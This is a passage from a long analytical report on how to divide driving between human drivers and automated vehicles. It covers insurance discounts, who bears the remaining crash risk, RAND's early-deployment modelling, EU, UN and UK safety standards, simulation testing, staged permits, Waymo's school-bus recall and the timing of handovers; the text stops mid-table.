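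Those figures also come from Tesla and share the problems of its other statistics, since owners choose when to switch the system on. According to Carrier Management (2026), it wasn't clear what data Lemonade itself had when the policy launched. Tesla, which has the most data, offered a much smaller monthly discount in its own insurance plan at the time, up to 10 percent for people who used FSD for more than half their miles. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, a trade group, wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of crashes before insurers rate automated miles differently (Noah Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

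FSD requires a person to supervise it, so Lemonade is pricing the combined risk of a person and a machine. A driverless car should cost the same to insure whoever sits in it, which would give the worst drivers the strongest reason to switch. Suppose a careful driver pays 6 cents a mile, a reckless one pays 30 cents, and a driverless mile costs 3 cents. Switching would save the careful driver 3 cents a mile and the reckless one 27 cents. With a flat half-price discount, the careful driver would still save 3 cents, but the reckless one would save only 15 cents.

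One of Quiggin's commenters expected insurers to bring about the policy by charging bad drivers so much that they had no other choice. The commenter also expected insurers to keep the savings unless competition forced prices down. High premiums would hurt poorer drivers most. Electric cars cost an average of $3,159 a year to insure in 2026, compared with $2,218 for gasoline cars, according to eMarketer. If the whole premium depended on miles, a Tesla owner paying the average electric-car premium would have to use FSD for about 60 percent of those miles for the discount to close the gap.

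Robotaxi passengers don't see an insurance price, because the operator buys the cover. Allianz Partners will insure Waymo's fleet in London and Munich, according to PYMNTS. An operator with fewer crashes should pay less for insurance and can charge lower fares, so insurance prices could still lead people to choose the safer controller, though less directly.

### Who bears the remaining harm

The rule minimizes total harm without considering who suffers it. Suppose people driving in the city by day have 3 crashes per million miles, of which 0.3 injure a pedestrian, while the machine has 1 crash per million miles but injures a pedestrian in half of them. Over 30 million miles, the machine would reduce total crashes from 90 to 30 but increase crashes that injure a pedestrian from 9 to 15. The rule would still assign the driving to the machine, making pedestrians less safe and everyone else safer.

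Waymo's record shows no such shift. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian, where the benchmark predicts 93, and the reductions for cyclists and motorcyclists are nearly as large. These three groups account for about 13 percent of Waymo's injury crashes and 20 percent of those in the human benchmark. The counts are small, so chance could explain part of the difference. But if the benchmark is right, even the upper ends of the 95 percent intervals are 84 percent below it for pedestrians, 74 percent for cyclists and 63 percent for motorcyclists. Cheap robotaxis could increase driving, but at these rates it would have to grow about 13-fold before pedestrians were worse off.

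People in other vehicles also benefit, but less than the people in the robotaxi. By subtraction from Waymo's figures, its cars have 0.24 crashes per million miles that set off airbags only in other people's vehicles, against 0.55 for human drivers. That rate is about 56 percent lower, while the rate of crashes that set off airbags in the Waymo itself is 95 percent lower. Many of the remaining crashes happen when another driver runs into the back of a Waymo, so this difference probably doesn't mean that the cars protect their passengers at others' expense.

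Philosophers disagree about how much such patterns matter. Utilitarians count every injury equally, whoever suffers it, so they would say the invented city is right to accept 6 more injured pedestrians to avoid 60 crashes, unless pedestrians' injuries are much worse. Others hold that society must be able to justify a risk to each person who bears it. Passengers choose to ride and benefit from the trip, while pedestrians do neither, so on this view moving risk from passengers to pedestrians is worse than the reverse. Waymo's record is easy to defend on this view because each group's risk has fallen. Its cars may injure some pedestrians whom no human driver would have hit, but nobody could have known that beforehand, and each of them faced a lower risk than before.

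A regulator can address this concern by letting the machine drive only if total harm falls and no group of road users faces a higher risk. The second condition requires more data, since each group accounts for only a fraction of the crashes.

*When human beings are like drunk robots* argues that selling driverless cars is unethical as long as they aren't safer than human drivers. It also argues that once they pose less risk to third parties, the law should forbid people to drive, because human drivers would then be "the moral equivalent of drunk robots". In the invented region, a ban in all conditions would raise the number of crashes from 117.5 to 147.5, because people there crash at lower rates than driverless cars do on freeways and in snow. Applied to each condition separately, the argument would support a ban only in the city.

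Focusing on third parties also changes which drivers a ban should reach first. *Risk to self versus risk to others* compared deaths among drivers with deaths among passengers, pedestrians and other people in the same crashes. Other people made up 63 percent of the deaths when the driver was 16 to 19, and 19 percent when the driver was 85 or older. A rule that minimizes all harm would ban both groups from driving. If the aim is only to protect others, the case for banning the teenagers is much stronger, and most of the decision about the oldest drivers would be left to them, since they bear most of the risk.

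## When to start and how fast to widen the machine's share

Assigning driving by measured risk requires knowing the machine's crash rate, which can be measured only by letting it drive. Someone therefore has to decide how safe the machine must appear before it starts and how quickly to increase its share of the driving.

### RAND's case for an early start

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compares three policies for when to start. One lets the public use self-driving cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver. The other two require the cars to be 75 or 90 percent safer.

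*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that estimates road deaths for each year in a future with self-driving cars and in one without them. The user supplies the inputs, including the growth in driving, the safety of ordinary cars, the speed of adoption, and the machines' safety at the start and later.

Leaving aside changes in how much people drive, the lives saved in a year equal the deaths expected without machines, times the machines' share of the miles, times the percentage by which they are safer. If 40,000 people would otherwise die, machines that drive 5 percent of the miles and are 10 percent safer save 200 lives, while machines that drive 80 percent and are 90 percent safer save 28,800.

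Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. In the long run, the early start saved more lives in all of them, and in the short run it did so in nearly all. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Start at 10% safer | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Cars about 90% safer than people | By 2035 | From the start |
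| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

By 2040, the cars in the first scenario are already about as safe as those in the second. Most of the 520,000 extra lives saved therefore come from 20 more years of adoption, and few come from the period when the cars were only slightly safer than human drivers.

### Two assumptions behind the result

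The first assumption is that the cars improve because they are on the road. RAND argues that driving software learns from varied miles, which small test fleets collect slowly. If developers could make their cars 90 percent safer by 2035 without selling any, far fewer people would die because of the wait. Kalra and Groves considered such rapid improvement implausible.

Waymo's record does not show steady improvement. Waymo (2023) reported 85 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.14 million driverless miles, a rate of 0.41 per million. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82 percent and the rate is 0.67. The early rate is based on about three crashes, so the true rate could have been from 0.09 to 1.2. Waymo has also moved into new areas and changed its benchmarks, so its software may have improved while the streets it drives on became more difficult.

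Waymo also never tested the policy that RAND recommended. Even the upper end of that early range was 56 percent below the human benchmark of the time, so we can infer little from its record about a fleet that starts 10 percent ahead.

The second assumption is that an early failure doesn't stop adoption. Kalra warned that a backlash against a crash "could grind the industry to a halt", even if the car was relatively safe. In the two scenarios, if a backlash wiped out all the benefits of an early start and waiting carried no such risk, the early start would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47 percent (1 − 580,000 ÷ 1,100,000). If the backlash only delayed wide use until 2040, the early start would lose little compared with waiting.

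Cruise is the best real test so far of whether one company's failure ends robotaxi service across the industry. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, California suspended the company's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a little over a year later. Waymo kept expanding, though it might not have if there had been a second failure or if it had been less established.

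RAND's conclusion was more cautious than its headline result. The report's closing passage, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), says that a safety threshold just above the average driver may be too permissive for the public, and that a "middle ground" may save the most lives. Kalra's husband was then president of Nuro, which develops self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the work.

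### The standards in law

Governments have mostly chosen a human driver as the standard, but they disagree about which one. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry proposed that authorities approve automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. This standard compares the machine with people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or tired.

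EU law uses a similar comparison. As adopted in 2022, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires fully automated vehicles to be free of "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The natural comparison for a robotaxi is therefore a human taxi driver, and taxi drivers are usually sober.

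The new UN rules set a higher standard. On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, requiring the systems to match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One of the two adopted texts binds countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and the other is a template that the US, China and Canada may turn into national law (Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A UN official told AFP that the rules should enter into force in January 2027 (CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

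The UN rules require manufacturers to present a safety case and let authorities audit how they manage safety, but set no maximum crash rate. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, each manufacturer explains how it applies the idea of a competent and careful driver, and no method is presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore meet the same standard using different definitions of that driver.

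An older UN rule, Regulation 157, is more specific. It covers Level 3 driving on motorways. For three kinds of motorway event, it provides two driver models to separate the crashes the system should avoid from those nobody could be expected to prevent (*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*). This works for a car cutting in ahead, but city streets present many more kinds of event.

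Britain has gone furthest in defining the careful-driver standard. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers and to make British roads safer overall. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, notes that the "careful and competent" standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes distracted, impaired or careless drivers. The consultation closed on September 9, and the final principles should go to Parliament in 2027, according to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association.

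Whether a machine passes can depend on which human drivers it is compared with. In the earlier example with a few drunk and reckless drivers, the average rate was 1.38 crashes per million miles, and careful drivers had a rate of 1. A machine with a rate of 1.2 would meet the German commission's standard but not the British or UN standards. To match the careful drivers, a machine would need a crash rate 28 percent below the average.

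Nobody can measure that gap on real roads, because nobody counts the miles that careful people drive. The UK government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than people have, but rejected it because early British fleets will be too small to give statistically significant results, local collision records are unreliable, and crash figures arrive only after the authorization decision. The concern about fleet size is a strong one, since showing that a fleet is 20 percent safer takes about 37 million miles at the injury crash rate Waymo uses as its benchmark for human drivers.

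Britain plans to judge self-driving cars by their behavior, such as whether they anticipate hazards and obey traffic rules. The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the fleet will be as safe as such drivers. This is the weakest step in the argument, because examiners can watch a car handle a few hundred situations well, but serious crashes come from situations that arise once in millions of miles.

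### What the public asks for

People want machines to be much safer than the law requires. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether they would accept different levels of traffic risk, with some judging human driving and others self-driving cars. The self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

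Waymo's injury crash rate is about 5.6 times lower than its human benchmark, so it would meet the first demand but not the second. The comparison is rough because the survey questions were about abstract risks, while Waymo's figure mostly covers minor injuries.

One reason for such demands is that many people believe they drive better than average, as Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argued in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). People who believe this expect a car that is only safer than the average driver to be less safe than driving themselves, and sober, careful drivers may be right.

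British findings are milder. The government had earlier proposed the "competent and careful" standard in a consultation, where 56 percent of respondents supported it and 39 percent opposed it. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures are weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. In six public workshops, people gave the standard moderate support and accepted it more readily once they knew that it required better driving than the average driver's. They described careful driving in terms of behavior, not crash statistics.

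### The first miles

A new machine has no crash record, so its first miles on public roads depend on other evidence, mostly from simulation, test tracks and supervised driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows what an outside examiner could do. The researchers, most of them at the University of Michigan, tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system that many researchers use.

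The first test resembles a driving exam and covers 14 skills, such as reacting to a car that cuts in or a pedestrian who steps out. For cut-ins, the researchers took 11,701 examples from real traffic and ranked them by how hard the following car had to brake. The test used more of the difficult cases, including some that called for harder braking than 99 percent of human drivers had needed. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant the system failed the skill.

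Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills. In simulation it never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it collided in 79 percent of cases when someone crossed elsewhere. When an oncoming car strayed into its lane, it crashed in 71 percent of cases. It was also too cautious in some of the skills it passed, for example by braking far more than necessary for a car that cut in.

The second test estimates a crash rate. Crashes are rare, so simulating ordinary traffic would take far too long. The researchers instead had the simulated cars make dangerous moves much more often and corrected for it. If a dangerous cut-in happens once every 100,000 miles in real traffic and once every 100 miles in the simulation, each crash it causes counts as one-thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gives the same average as ordinary traffic with far fewer miles.

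Autoware had 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate of human drivers in Michigan, who had 3.00 per million. Even if people crash two or three times as often as the records show, Autoware's rate is still at least 300 times higher. Liu and colleagues note that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to judge robotaxis already in service.

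The tests also found faults that nobody had been looking for. Autoware stopped unexpectedly in certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

A simulation test is better at rejecting bad systems than at approving good ones. Suppose the simulation omits a hazard that causes one extra crash per million miles. That error is trivial for a system that crashes 3,000 times per million miles, but for one that crashes three times, it is a third of the total and could change whether the machine is judged better than people.

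### Permit stages and the pace of expansion

California lets a company onto public roads in stages. The DMV first issues a permit to test with a driver behind the wheel, then one to test without a driver, and then one to deploy the cars commercially. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge them. In the first stage, the evidence is mostly records of the test driver taking over and simulations of what would have happened otherwise. The second stage provides the first data on crashes and miles driven without a human behind the wheel.

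Rules the DMV proposed in 2025 would require developers of ordinary cars to drive at least 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. At the national rate of 3.3 police-reported crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would average 0.165 crashed vehicles over that distance. The chance of having no such crash would be 85 percent for a machine as safe as human drivers, 72 percent for one twice as dangerous, and 19 percent for one ten times as dangerous. At the rate measured for Autoware, a fleet would have about 150 crashes of all kinds. The 50,000-mile minimum can therefore stop a system that is far more dangerous than human drivers, but it cannot be relied on to stop one that is only twice as dangerous.

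Britain is also starting small, with a pilot program launched in May 2026 to gather evidence from real operations before full authorization, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*.

One way to set the pace is to limit the extra harm each stage could do if the machine were as bad as the evidence allows. Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, engineers are confident that the machine has no more than 10, and the regulator accepts at most two extra injury crashes per stage. The machine could then cause up to 6.23 extra injury crashes per million miles, so the first stage can be about 320,000 miles long.

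If the fleet has no injury crash in that stage, the rule of three lowers the worst plausible rate to about 9.4 per million miles, and the next stage can be about 360,000 miles. After another clean stage the worst plausible rate is 4.4, only slightly above the human rate, and the third stage can be about 3 million miles. A clean third stage lowers it to about 0.8, well below the human rate, and the limit on miles disappears. The fleet expands slowly at first and then very fast because the limit depends on the gap between the worst plausible rate and the human rate.

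A machine as safe as Waymo's would get through the first two stages without an injury crash about 64 percent of the time. If it did have one, the regulator would recalculate the worst case and the next stage would be shorter. The scheme doesn't address deaths, because a stage of this size has too few miles to measure the death rate.

### Carrying evidence to a new release or a new city

A crash record from one version of the software in one set of cities is only partly relevant to the next version or to other cities. Suppose Waymo released new software that drove 4 million miles and had 6 injury crashes, or 1.5 per million miles. At the old rate of 0.67, the fleet would have had about 2.7, and six or more would happen by chance about 5 or 6 percent of the time. If analysts add the new miles to the old 271 million, the combined rate is 0.69, which hides the possible increase. If they look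 only at the new release, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 3.3, which is too wide to show whether the new software is worse.

Insurers have a standard answer to this problem, called credibility weighting. They estimate the risk of a group as a mixture of its own record and the average of all groups:

Estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × overall rate, with Z = w ÷ (w + K)

Here *w* is the group's miles. *K* is large when rates vary a lot within each group, and small when the groups' true rates differ a lot. A group with *K* miles gets a weight of one-half on its own record.

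Jang's insurance paper, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, applies this to 648 reported Waymo crashes of every severity in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. The weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. Austin had 74 crashes in an estimated 7.29 million miles, or 10.15 per million, compared with 5.59 per million for the four cities together. Austin's weight is 7.29 ÷ (7.29 + 56), or 0.115, so its estimated rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or about 6.1 crashes per million miles.

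That weight is surprisingly low for a city with 74 crashes. It is low because Jang found that rates within a city varied far more between quarters and software versions than chance would produce. If chance alone caused this variation, Austin's weight would be about 0.9 and its estimate about 9.7.

The caution was probably justified, because the Austin mileage looks wrong. Jang divided the fleet's miles among cities by each city's share of all miles driven through 2025, and most of Austin's miles are recent. Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles there by June 2026, about 10 million of them in the first half of that year, so Jang's estimate of 7.29 million is almost certainly too low for the eleven months studied. Austin's true rate was probably much closer to the average.

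The paper also forecasts crash rates for cities where Waymo has no record, by comparing their streets, population and human crashes with those of cities where it already drives. Boston resembles San Francisco, for instance, and Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix. The median forecasts run from 0.7 to 1.2 crashes per million miles, but every city in the data had between 2.9 and 10.2. In the model, the software version used for most of the driving has a rate about six times higher, and the forecasts apparently leave that out. Multiplying them by six gives 4 to 7, which is within the range of the cities in the data.

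The ranges are more informative than the medians. Boston's range runs from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles, so the forecast excludes very little. Driving in Boston would narrow it. If the fleet had no crashes in its first million miles there, the median forecast would fall from 1.18 to 0.55, and with three crashes it would rise to 2.19. Jang trained a program to judge how similar two cities are, and estimates that it would take about twelve cities to show that the program's judgments predict crash rates better than a simpler measure of similarity.

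### Claims that assume the worst

Credibility weighting needs records from several groups. A company with one fleet and no deaths can instead use conservative Bayesian inference, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* applies to self-driving cars. The company states how confident it was before the drive that its cars met an ambitious target. The analysts then make the assumptions least favorable to the cars about everything the company did not state.

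Let θ be that earlier confidence, ε the target rate per mile, and *p* the human rate that the company wants to beat. The least favorable case puts all of θ exactly at the target and everything else just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the confidence that the machine's rate is no worse than *p* is then at least:

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(p − ε) × n))

A company might aim for a death rate 80 percent below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. If it starts out 90 percent confident that its cars meet this target, it needs 86 million miles without a death to reach 95 percent confidence. If it starts out only 50 percent confident, it needs 338 million, more than the 275 million RAND calculated in 2016. One death would divide the odds that the cars meet the target by at least five.

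Evidence from an earlier software release can enter only through θ. A company that changed one module might argue for a high θ, but one that rewrote its planner should not. The method guards against optimistic guesses about the shape of the risk distribution, but a regulator still has to ask what justifies setting θ at 90 percent, since that value can cut the required distance by three-quarters.

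### Waymo in Atlanta

Atlanta shows how well a safety record from some cities can predict results in another. Waymo had strong results in four cities when it began driving in Atlanta. From those results, analysts could have assumed that its cars would keep either the same crash rate or the same advantage over local drivers.

In the four other cities, Waymo's cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 18 percent of the human rate there. Applying the 0.67 rate to Waymo's 8.6 million miles in Atlanta through June 2026 predicts about 6 crashes. Applying the 18 percent to Atlanta's human benchmark, which is high at 6.44 per million miles, predicts about 10. Waymo had about 7, which is compatible with both predictions, so the choice between the two methods is still open.

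The Phoenix data support the first method, carrying over the crash rate. Human drivers there have only 1.95 injury crashes per million miles. Carrying over Waymo's advantage would predict 18 percent of that, or 0.35, but its actual rate is 0.56. A sensible default would be to use whichever prediction is worse for the machine, which means carrying over the advantage to cities with dangerous streets and the crash rate to cities with safe ones.

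Evidence from Atlanta came quickly, at least for minor injuries. By March 2026, after 5.4 million miles there, Waymo reported 86 percent fewer injury crashes and 94 percent fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and both differences were statistically significant. Given the local human rate, one million miles with at most one injury crash would already have been strong evidence of a lower rate. For serious injuries, the evidence still has to come from the other cities.

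### Faults that a whole fleet shares

A fault in a fleet's software affects every car at once, while a bad human driver does damage only on that person's own miles. Crash counts can reveal some of these faults quickly. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo has about 2.7 injury crashes a week. If an update made its cars as dangerous as human drivers, the increase to 15 a week would show within about three days. If the update raised the rate by half, detecting the change reliably would take about 11 weeks, during which the fleet would have about 15 extra injury crashes.

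A company can limit the harm from a bad release by giving it to a few cars first and comparing them with the rest on the same streets. But 5 percent of Waymo's fleet drives only about 200,000 miles a week, so those cars would have little more than one injury crash a week even if the new release were ten times as dangerous as the old one.

Some faults may never appear in the crash rate. In the fall of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing to let children on or off. Austin's school district, whose buses carry cameras, counted at least 19 cases by late November, including several after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation, and in December Waymo recalled the software on more than 3,000 cars.

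Waymo's cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin without hitting a child. Austin is also where Waymo has its lowest injury crash rate, 0.52 per million miles, so a regulator who looked only at crashes would have seen its best record in the city where the fault was best documented. Suppose the cars passed five stopped buses per million miles and one pass in 10,000 struck a child. The fleet would then hit a child about once in 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, that is once in nearly ten years, far too rarely for a crash comparison to reveal the fault.

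### When to pull back

Regulators therefore need signals that come sooner than crashes. The UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report significant safety events, according to Inside Global Tech. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs). Several other signals could justify reducing the machine's share of the driving.

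| Signal | What it can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic violations, by type | Faults like the one with school buses | Someone has to record them |
| Hard braking per mile | Hazards that the car notices late | Hard braking is sometimes right |
| Cars stuck in traffic or in the way of fire engines | Situations that the software can't resolve | Little direct link to injuries |
| Driving outside the operating domain | Failure to recognize fog, floods or closed roads | The company may be the only witness |
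| A fault that returns after a fix | A cause that the company hasn't understood | Shows up only after a second round of risk |

The last signal, a fault that recurs after a fix, deserves the most weight. A first fault may be bad luck, but a repeat suggests that the company's testing doesn't reproduce what happens on the street.

A company can pull back without stopping its whole fleet. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads during the hours when buses load and unload, until it had solved the problem. That would have removed only the doubtful condition from the operating domain, but Waymo kept driving during those hours.

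Such a pause also adds risk. Suppose the fleet drives 200,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours. If people drove those miles instead, at the human benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about one extra injury crash every two weeks. A regulator has to weigh that against the small chance that a car will ignore a stopped bus and hit a child. A pause of a few weeks is easier to defend than a year-long one, and easier still if the cars can keep driving on streets without buses.

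Deciding when to lift the restriction takes much less evidence than a crash comparison. If the old software drove past one stopped bus in 200, 600 encounters in a row without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the new version does better. Waymo could collect some of those encounters with a person behind the wheel, before any driverless car met another school bus.

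## Handing control over during a trip

In the invented region, assigning driving by condition results in 30 fewer crashes a year than letting the machine drive everywhere, but only if changing drivers adds no risk. Changing drivers between trips adds almost none, because whoever drives next can look around before setting off. During a trip, someone has to take over a moving car, often because the road ahead has just become difficult.

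The person asked to take over may not be watching the road. In 2012 Google let several employees use its self-driving cars for the freeway part of their commute and told them to pay attention the whole time. Cameras in the cars showed them relaxing, and one turned around to look for a phone charger on the back seat. Hod Lipson, an engineer, and Melba Kurman, a technology writer, describe this in the Nautilus article *Your Robot Car Should Ignore You*.

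A driver who looks up again still needs time to work out where the other vehicles are and why the car is handing over control. The driver may also be wrong about who is in control, for example by assuming the car is still steering after the system has switched off. Researchers call this a mode error. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 shut down over the Atlantic because of ice. The pilots were confused and out of practice, and they flew the plane into the sea, killing all 228 people on board. They had about four minutes to understand what was happening, while a driver usually has seconds.

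### How long people need

*Takeover time* is the time between the car's request to take over and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 papers on the subject. One analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, but individual studies' averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, probably because many of those drivers were already watching the road.

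The average takeover time is a poor basis for setting warning times, because some drivers take far longer than most. Suppose takeover times follow a typical skewed curve with an average of 2.72 seconds and a median of 2.2. About 4 percent of drivers would then need more than the 7 seconds of warning that many studies use, and 1 percent would need more than 10. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 meters in 2.72 seconds and 233 meters in 7.

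Drivers can also respond before they understand the situation. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites experiments in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning and most safely with 7, but were most aware of their surroundings with 16 to 30. The studies that Liang and colleagues compared recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, which leave drivers an average of 6 seconds to spare after they take over.

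Earlier warnings are not always better, since a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time, for instance from where the driver is looking, and add a margin. Some relevant driver traits are hard for a car to detect. *Highly automated driving* found that working memory best predicted whether a driver avoided a collision after taking over, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience.

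Cars can give drivers far less warning than any of these recommendations. In the real-car tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars that reached the limits of their steering systems warned the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane.

### The Michigan experiment

People and machines miss different things, so a car with both should hit fewer obstacles than a car with only one. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, tested this in a simple driving simulator at the University of Michigan. Eleven people aged 23 to 40 steered a military vehicle along a winding road at a constant 36 km/h. Each run had ten obstacles on the center line, which came into view about 4 seconds ahead. The researchers hid two of the ten from the person and another two from the machine, and told the participants this.

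Each person drove three runs alone and three with each of these ways of sharing control:

- **Autopilot:** The machine steers while the person watches and can press a button to take over.
- **Active safety:** The person steers, and the machine takes over the wheel when it expects a collision.
- **Haptic shared control:** Both act on the steering wheel all the time. The person feels the machine's steering through the wheel and can overpower it by gripping harder or let it lead by relaxing.

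The table shows how many obstacles each arrangement hit.

| Who steered | Nothing hidden from whoever steered | Hidden from the person | Hidden from the machine | All obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | – | 20% |
| Machine alone | 0 of 24 | – | 6 of 6 | 20% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |
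| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |

When driving alone, the person and the machine each hit every obstacle they couldn't see and avoided the rest. Sharing control prevented most of those collisions. It should have prevented all of them, because each obstacle was visible to at least one of the two.

Most of the remaining hits happened with active safety, when the machine tried to steer around something the person couldn't see and participants often refused to let go of the wheel. With autopilot, participants were slow to realize that the machine had missed an obstacle. They began to swerve 8.3 meters before it on average, compared with 11.4 meters when driving alone, a delay of about 0.3 seconds.

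Sharing control also led to hits on 9 of the 594 obstacles that both could see, or 1.5 percent. If sharing made no difference, there would be about a 3 percent chance of all nine hits falling in the shared runs, so the effect is probably real.

Whether sharing is worth that drawback depends on how often each controller misses an obstacle. In the experiment, each missed a fifth of them, far more than a real driver would. If each instead missed a fraction *f*, either one alone would hit that fraction of the obstacles. At the experiment's rates, a pair sharing control would hit a fraction of about 0.015 + 0.12 × *f*. These fractions are equal when *f* is about 1.7 percent, so a driver who misses fewer than one obstacle in 58 would do better alone. This is only a rough guide, because people may behave differently when failures are rare. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that they would become less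 vigilant.

The researchers concluded that haptic shared control performed best overall. Participants did steer around obstacles more smoothly with it, but the hit counts are weaker evidence because chance could easily explain the overall differences among the three schemes. The only clear difference in hits was that active safety did worse when participants couldn't see the obstacle.

### What a switching policy weighs

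A car that always gives control to whoever looks safer at that moment may switch too often. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, add the cost of switching to the calculation. Their program looks for the policy with the lowest total over a trip of:

cost of what happens on the road + cost of using the current controller + cost of changing controllers

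The middle term limits human control by adding a penalty for each moment the person drives. The last term penalizes changes of control, so the best policy sometimes leaves the less safe controller in charge because switching would add more to the total penalty than it would remove.

The researchers tested the program on a simulated three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine had trained on empty roads, so it drove well there but badly in heavy traffic. The simulated person made occasional misjudgments everywhere. Over thousands of short drives, the program learned to use the machine in light traffic and the person in heavy traffic. It switched to the person more often when switching and human driving carried no penalty.

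The main weakness is the assumption that people drive as well just after a handover as they do at other times. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that this is often false. Their program also learns by trying both controllers, which is harmless in a simulation but would put people at risk on a road.

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, also consider whether the person will actually step in. Suppose the machine is driving, and let:

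- *D* be how much lower the expected future cost would be if the person drove
- *h* be the person's cost of taking over
- *a* be the machine's cost of changing control
- *p* be the chance that the person takes over without being asked

Trying to take over always carries a penalty *h* and brings a benefit *D* with probability *p*, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is greater than h ÷ p. With h = 0.3, an alert person with p = 0.7 should step in once *D* exceeds 0.43, while a sleepy person with p = 0.3 should wait until it exceeds 1. The machine can instead ask for help, which carries a total penalty of h + a but always works in this model. If a = 0.2, asking is worthwhile once *D* exceeds 0.5. When *p* is below h ÷ (h + a), here 0.6, the machine should ask instead of relying on the person to notice.

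A person who is driving should hand over to the machine only if its expected cost is lower by more than h + a. When the two expected costs are closer than that, whoever is driving should keep driving.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested their policy for switching control between a person and a machine on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. The policy's penalty score, where lower is better, was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always had control and 45.6 when the machine did. These are reductions of 6 and 11 percent, though the paper's conclusion gives 35 and 47. A simpler rule, which called in the person whenever the drone was too far off target, scored 55.3, so a plausible switching rule can do worse than leaving either the person or the machine in control throughout. The researchers invented the person's behavior and gave it to the policy in advance, so these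 results can't be used to predict the benefit in a real car.

### When a handover pays

If the invented region needs 10 million handovers a year to prevent 30 crashes, assigning driving by condition reduces total crashes only if handovers cause fewer than 3 crashes per million. That limit is about the risk of driving one mile at the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

A handover lowers the overall risk if the difference between the two crash rates, multiplied by the miles until control changes back, is greater than the risk of all the handovers involved. In the region, people have 0.2 fewer crashes per million miles than the machine on daytime freeways and 4 fewer in snow, so handing control to a person prevents far more crashes per mile in snow.

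| Where the person takes over | Handovers a year | Crashes saved before counting handovers | Most risk each handover may add |
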